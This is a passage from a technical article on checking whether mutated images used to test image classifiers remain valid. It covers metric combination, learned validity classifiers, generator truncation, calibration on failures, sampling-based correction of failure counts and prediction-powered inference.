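Metrics can complement each other if their errors differ. Suppose five metrics each have a correlation of 0.3 with the labels. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.67 with the labels. If every pair of them has a correlation of 0.9, the best weighted sum reaches only 0.31.

One metric can also help a classifier interpret another. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, people's accuracy held until VIF fell to about 0.22 for brightness changes and about 0.40 for JPEG compression. A VIF of 0.30 is therefore probably acceptable for a brightened image but probably not for a compressed one. VIF can't separate the two cases, but histogram correlation may, because brightening changes the histogram much more than compression does. A decision tree can split on histogram correlation and then apply a different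 VIF limit in each branch.

Histogram correlation could help the classifier even if it had no relationship with validity by itself. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates this general point with a figure captioned "A variable useless by itself can be useful together with others," as quoted by Data Science Central. Ghobari's earlier version chose metrics mainly by their individual correlations with the labels, which could discard a metric that is useful only in combination with others. The later paper gives the classifier all thirteen metrics.

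### Defects that no metric registers

Combining metrics can't recover information that all of them miss. Suppose an editor adds the same snow to two copies of a photograph of a cracked insulator but removes the crack from one. The crack covers perhaps 40 of the image's 163,840 pixels. If all thirteen scores are the same for both versions, a classifier that uses only these scores will give both the same label, whatever its weights, and at least one label will be wrong.

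More labels won't help either. If 1,000 pairs have nearly identical scores and 100 of them have lost their defect, the classifier can learn that 90% of such pairs are valid, but not which ones. With α at 80%, it accepts all 1,000, including the 100 invalid ones, while with α at 95% it accepts none and the person has to label them all.

Lost defects are more dangerous when they are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs have lost their defect, the classifier is 98% confident and accepts every pair, even at the stricter threshold. Active learning selects the pairs the classifier is uncertain about, and it isn't uncertain here, so the person never sees the 20 bad images. The paper doesn't report how many images the company's experts rejected for a changed defect, so it is unclear how many of HiL-TV's errors are of this kind.

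A new metric could help if it measured the right thing, for instance by using a network trained to find cracks to compare only the insulators. But the tester would have to know about the problem in advance.

### Learning the features from the images

In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam and colleagues train a validity classifier on human labels instead of choosing metrics. They take VGG16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and replace its last layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid". They train only the new layers on the human labels, so a few hundred images are enough. All of these images had made a classifier fail.

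DeepNaqqal matched human judgments on 98.0% of the handwritten digits, 85.9% of the house numbers and 96.1% of the ImageNet images. GPT-5.1, a multimodal model that received a definition of validity but no examples, matched them on 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2%. Accepting every image would have been right on about 96% of the digits and 81% of the house numbers, calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts. DeepNaqqal did only modestly better than this baseline on both sets, and GPT-5.1 did worse.

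DeepNaqqal needs few labels. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.3 points when it was trained on a tenth of the data. It handles images from new generators less well. When Maryam and colleagues trained it on house numbers from four generators and tested it on the fifth, its accuracy averaged 81.9%, only about one point better than accepting every image as valid.

Unlike HiL-TV, DeepNaqqal receives only the mutated image. It could learn to recognise a badly drawn insulator, but it can't detect whether an insulator that looks intact was cracked in the seed image.

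## A testing pipeline that uses both

Raters who see the seed image alongside the mutated one can check whether the mutation removed a crack, but only if the tester has told them that cracks must stay. Writing down what a mutation must preserve is the first of seven steps in a pipeline that combines metrics with human labels. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but none of their studies ran all seven together.

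| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. State what each mutation must change and keep | Inference from ratings in which the properties came apart |
| 2. Limit the generator | One small experiment |
| 3. Choose a metric for each property | Experiments on single properties, such as the shape of the road |
| 4. Calibrate it on human labels for each mutation and data set | Experiments in which the right limit differed between mutations and data sets |
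| 5. Remove only clearly invalid images automatically | Inference, though HiL-TV tested a related rule |
| 6. Have people check random samples of accepted and rejected images | Experiments on benchmark labels, not on mutated images |
| 7. Report corrected counts | Sampling theory, and one check on benchmark labels |

### Before the filter

For the power grid, the tester might write that snow must appear on the ground and in the air, that all equipment must keep its place and its defects, and that the expected answer is the same as for the seed image. This list determines what people must judge later. A tester who asked only whether images were faithful to the seed would keep the driving scenes in which InstructPix2Pix failed to add snow.

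The second step is to limit the generator, because nobody has to filter out an invalid image that it never makes. Dola and colleagues give another reason, which is that invalid images can falsely inflate measures of test coverage. For a formula, the tester can limit the strength of the change. For a generator that works with latent vectors, one option is *truncation*, which pulls each vector w towards the average vector w̄:

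w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector is unchanged, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Merabishvili and colleagues tried six values of ψ while searching for images that a classifier got wrong. For each value, two assessors judged whether each of 25 such images was a valid example of its intended class. They answered "yes" or "no" without knowing the value of ψ, and settled disagreements by discussion. Diversity in the table is the average LPIPS distance between the accepted images.

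| ψ | MNIST: accepted of 25 | MNIST: diversity | Fashion MNIST: accepted of 25 | CIFAR-10: accepted of 25 | CIFAR-10: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 23 | 13 | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 24 | 13 | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 25 | 16 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 25 | 15 | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 24 | 17 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 25 | 16 | 0.338 |

On MNIST, the share of accepted images rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at ψ = 0.6. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for this 36-point gain is wide, from about 11 to 61 points (calculated from the counts). The gain will also tend to be overstated because ψ = 0.6 was the best of five settings. On CIFAR-10, the increase from 13 to 17 images could easily be due to chance, and Fashion MNIST left little room for improvement.

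Truncation also made the accepted digits more alike at ψ = 0.6 than without it, so the tester loses some of the unusual images that might expose other failures. The researchers also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, and only as far as necessary. This took about 11 seeds per accepted image on MNIST, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation, but it hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

In the third step, the tester assigns a metric to each property on the list. For a contrast change, for example, the tester can measure alignment by comparing the image with the exact result. For an edit that closes the eyes, the MSE outside the eye region can measure faithfulness. Label preservation has no comparable metric, so people must judge it. A multimodal judge can serve at most as an intermediate check.

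### Calibrating on failures

Setting a metric's threshold requires human labels, which should come from the same mutation and data set as the images being tested. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, SelfOracle accepted all of DeepJanus's readable handwritten digits but none of its readable house numbers.

The labels should also come from images on which the system under test failed, because a search for failures collects invalid images, as it did in the study of *DILLEMA*. In a hypothetical run, a tester makes 100,000 mutated images, of which 90,000 are valid, meaning here that people recognise the content and still give it the seed's label. The model gets 6% of the valid images wrong, which is 5,400 real failures, and contradicts the oracle on 4,600 of the 10,000 invalid images. Invalid images are 10% of the run but 46% of the 10,000 reported failures.

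Suppose a filter accepts 89% of valid images and 26% of invalid ones. If the tester calibrates it on randomly chosen mutated images, 97% of the images it accepts will be valid. With the same error rates, it accepts about 6,000 of the failures, and only 80% of those are valid.

Questionable labels are also concentrated among models' apparent mistakes on benchmarks of unmutated images. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. In 298 cases (44%), the prediction was correct, the case was unclear, or the original label was wrong.

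A filter's error rates can also change from one set of images to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used multimodal judges to find wrong labels in sets of difficult images. The judges found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet images that a screen for failures had selected. In another group of difficult images they found only 40%, so they called 17% of the labels wrong when the true share was 32%. A threshold calibrated on one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

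The other selection effect is that a search that tries to improve a metric will also find images that the metric scores too favourably. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) demonstrates this deliberately by over-optimising scores based on Inception features, which improves the scores without making the images look better. In *HoOPOE* (2026), a study of computer-generated holograms, a metric built on models of human vision predicted high quality for results that could be visibly degraded. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the metrics that best assess image quality are not necessarily effective as training objectives.

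Test generators run the same risk. Merabishvili and colleagues' search recorded an image only if its SSIM and L₂ distance to the starting image met fixed thresholds. All 25 digits made without truncation therefore passed both checks, but the assessors rejected 14 of them. Some of the starting images may already have been unreadable, since a generator made those too.

A tester should therefore keep at least one metric out of the search and use it only for checking. Weissl and colleagues' HyNeA penalises pixel differences from the starting image while it searches, so a low pixel difference is weak evidence of image quality. The search did not use FID. Across nine learning-rate settings on ImageNet classes, with 20 images per setting, ranking the settings by FID gave similar results to ranking them by people's realism ratings (a rank correlation of 0.82). The researchers then used FID to choose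 settings for portraits and driving scenes, where they had no ratings. This is a reasonable shortcut for tuning, but it assumes that the agreement holds for those images.

### Filtering and sampling

The filter should remove only images that are clearly invalid. Metrics are least reliable for borderline images, which may include real failures, such as a pedestrian who is barely visible in fog. Suppose people have labelled 200 failures from one mutation and judged 110 of them valid. The tester could then choose the strictest threshold that rejects no more than two of the 110. The filter's true rejection rate for valid images could still be between 5% and 6%. People can label the images close to the threshold, and Ghobari and colleagues' HiL-TV is one way to use those labels.

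People then check a random sample of the accepted images and another of the rejected ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows how many errors a check of only one group can miss. An algorithm had flagged 11% of ImageNet's validation images as possibly mislabelled, and a check of the flagged images led to an estimate of 6% wrong labels overall. Experts then reviewed one unflagged image from each of the thousand classes and found about 16% of them mislabelled. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, these errors raised the estimate by 14 percentage points, to about 20%.

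Raters should see accepted and rejected images in one shuffled series, without the filter's decision or the model's answer, and should be able to answer that they can't decide. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters could judge a model's supposed mistake to be a clear mistake, no mistake, or undecidable, and they chose "undecidable" for a noticeable share of the images. Such images are invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, but the tester should count them separately to show how much the results depend on treating them as invalid.

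### Correcting the count

In the invented run, the tester knows only that the filter accepted 6,000 of the 10,000 failures and rejected 4,000. People check 300 of the accepted images and find 240 valid (80%). They also check 200 of the rejected images and find 30 valid (15%). If N is the number of images in a group, n the number sampled and p the share that people judged valid, the estimated number of valid failures is

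Nₐpₐ + Nᵣpᵣ = 6,000 × 0.80 + 4,000 × 0.15 = 5,400,

where a stands for accepted and r for rejected. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( Nₐ² pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + Nᵣ² pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)/nᵣ ) = 1.96 · √(19,200 + 10,200) ≈ 340.

The tester can report about 5,060 to 5,740 valid failures. The estimate matches the true number exactly because the invented samples are perfectly representative. The unchecked counts would have been 10,000 without the filter and 6,000 with it. Sampling only the accepted images would have given an estimate of 4,800 and missed the 600 valid failures that the filter discarded.

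The formula assumes that people's labels are correct. Its margin covers only the luck of the draw, so adding images makes it narrower even if the raters share a bias. Suppose they accept 95% of the valid images but also 15% of the invalid ones. The *Rogan–Gladen correction* gives the true share in each group as

(p − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15).

This comes to 81% for the accepted images and zero for the rejected ones, so the raters could have been wrong about all 30 rejected images they called valid. The corrected total is 4,875, which lies outside the original interval. To use this correction, the tester needs the raters' error rates, for instance from images that a panel of experts has also labelled.

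*Hard or Mislabeled?* checks this kind of correction, with multimodal judges in place of human raters. Corrected for the judges' error rates, the estimated share of wrong labels in one sample was 39%. A person who labelled the images without seeing the judges' answers found 41%, with an interval of 33% to 48%. The two results agree well, but this person could reach a decision on only 143 of the 200 images.

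A failure rate also needs a corrected denominator. The invented run had 10,000 reported failures on 100,000 images, or 10%, while the true rate is 5,400 out of 90,000, or 6%. To estimate the 90,000, people must also check a sample of the images that the model passed. That sample can reveal missed failures too.

### Prediction-powered inference

A related method can use any score, not just a decision to accept or reject. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from an automatic prediction f for every image and a human label Y for a small random sample. To estimate the share of valid images, they compute

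(average of f over the N unlabelled images) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled images).

The second average, the *rectifier*, measures how much the predictions overcount. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(s²/n + t²/N), where s² is the variance of f − Y and t² is the variance of f.

In the invented run, f is 1 if the filter accepts an image and 0 if not. Suppose the 500 labelled images were a single random sample that happened to contain 300 accepted and 200 rejected ones. The filter wrongly accepted 60 and wrongly rejected 30, so it overcounts by 30/500, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from its acceptance rate of 60% gives 54%, or 5,400 valid failures again. The margin is about 380, compared with 440 for the 500 human labels alone.

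Poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. If DAIV's decisions on Riccio and Tonella's images served as f, the variance of f − Y would be 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the human labels, so the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying f by a weight λ that depends on how well the predictions track the labels. With the best weight, DAIV would not widen the interval, but it would reduce the labelling by only about 1%. The filter in the invented run would reach a margin of about 340, the same as in the two-group calculation.

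The method has two conditions that a tester can easily violate. The labelled images must come from the same population as the others. This rules out labels from active learning, which favours images that are difficult for the classifier. The predictions must also be independent of the labelled sample, so the tester can't reuse the images that set the filter's threshold.

### How many labels, and from whom

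Three common uses of mutated images need very different amounts of human work. The numbers in the table come from sampling-error calculations, not from an experiment.

| Use | Images with human labels | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Screening during development | About 50 per mutation, repeated when the generator changes | Two members of the team |
| Comparing two generators | About 80 to 290 per generator | Several lay raters per image, or specialists for specialist classes |
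| Evidence for a safety-critical system | Every failure that serves as evidence, and at least 300 accepted and several hundred rejected images per mutation | A panel of domain experts |

During development, the tester mainly wants to catch broken mutations early. Having people rate fifty images gives the share of valid ones to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a mutation that mostly produces valid images from one that mostly doesn't. Between these checks, metrics alone can screen the images, as long as nobody publishes the resulting number of failures.

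Comparing generators requires human labels because metrics may favour one of them. The tester needs about 80 images per generator for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% valid images, and 290 for a difference between 70% and 80%. With 25 images per generator, the tester has an 80% chance only of detecting differences as large as the one between ψ = 1 and ψ = 0.6 on MNIST.

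Metrics can reduce this work. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, extended prediction-powered inference to comparisons of two systems and tested it on machine translation. In the paired version, both systems process the same inputs, and raters score both outputs. If the metric has scored many more outputs than people have, the share of human labels it saves is about

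r²,

where r is the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels and one of 0.2 saves only 4%. The sign doesn't matter, so even a metric that tends to prefer the worse output can help. Pairing was generally more efficient on the translation data, but Gao and colleagues show that this depends on the data. For image generators, pairing would mean giving both the same seeds, which is impossible if one of them starts from random noise.

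For a safety-critical system, sampling error matters more. If experts check 300 accepted images and find none invalid, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted images are invalid. Checking the rejected images is even more important. If 20 of 4,000 rejected images show a child in fog whom the system overlooked, a random sample of 200 will miss all 20 about 36% of the time. With a sample of 600, that risk falls to about 4%.

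Vasudevan and colleagues' review is a useful example of how to check the failures that serve as evidence. They avoided crowd workers because the remaining mistakes were too hard for non-experts to judge. All five reviewers judged each of the 221 predictions that no earlier panel had assessed, then discussed every image on which they disagreed. Sometimes a single reviewer had noticed evidence that changed the outcome. However, the reviewers saw the model's prediction from the start, which may have made them more willing to accept it. For safety evidence, experts should record a first judgement before they see the prediction.

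The panel also graded the severity of the 378 mistakes that remained and considered 41% of them major, meaning that someone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. Only about 154 of the original 676 apparent failures were therefore major.

### What to disclose

According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the most common measure of a test generator's success is the number of inputs that reveal errors within a given budget. In the invented run, that number would be 10,000. Readers can judge what such a number is worth if the tester also discloses:

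- what each mutation was supposed to change and keep, with the generator's version and settings, including limits such as ψ;
- where the seeds came from, and whether people could label them before the mutation;
- every metric and threshold, and which of them the search used as a target or a constraint;
- how many labels set each threshold, and whether they came from random mutated images or from failures;
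- the number of images generated, passed, failed, accepted, rejected and sampled, separately for each mutation;
- the exact question and answer options, who the raters were, how many judged each image, and whether they saw the seed or the model's answer;
- the raters' agreement, and the treatment of split votes and "can't tell";
- the corrected count with its interval, and the assumed error rate of the human labels, even if it is zero;
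- the sampled images with their individual ratings, if privacy and licences allow.
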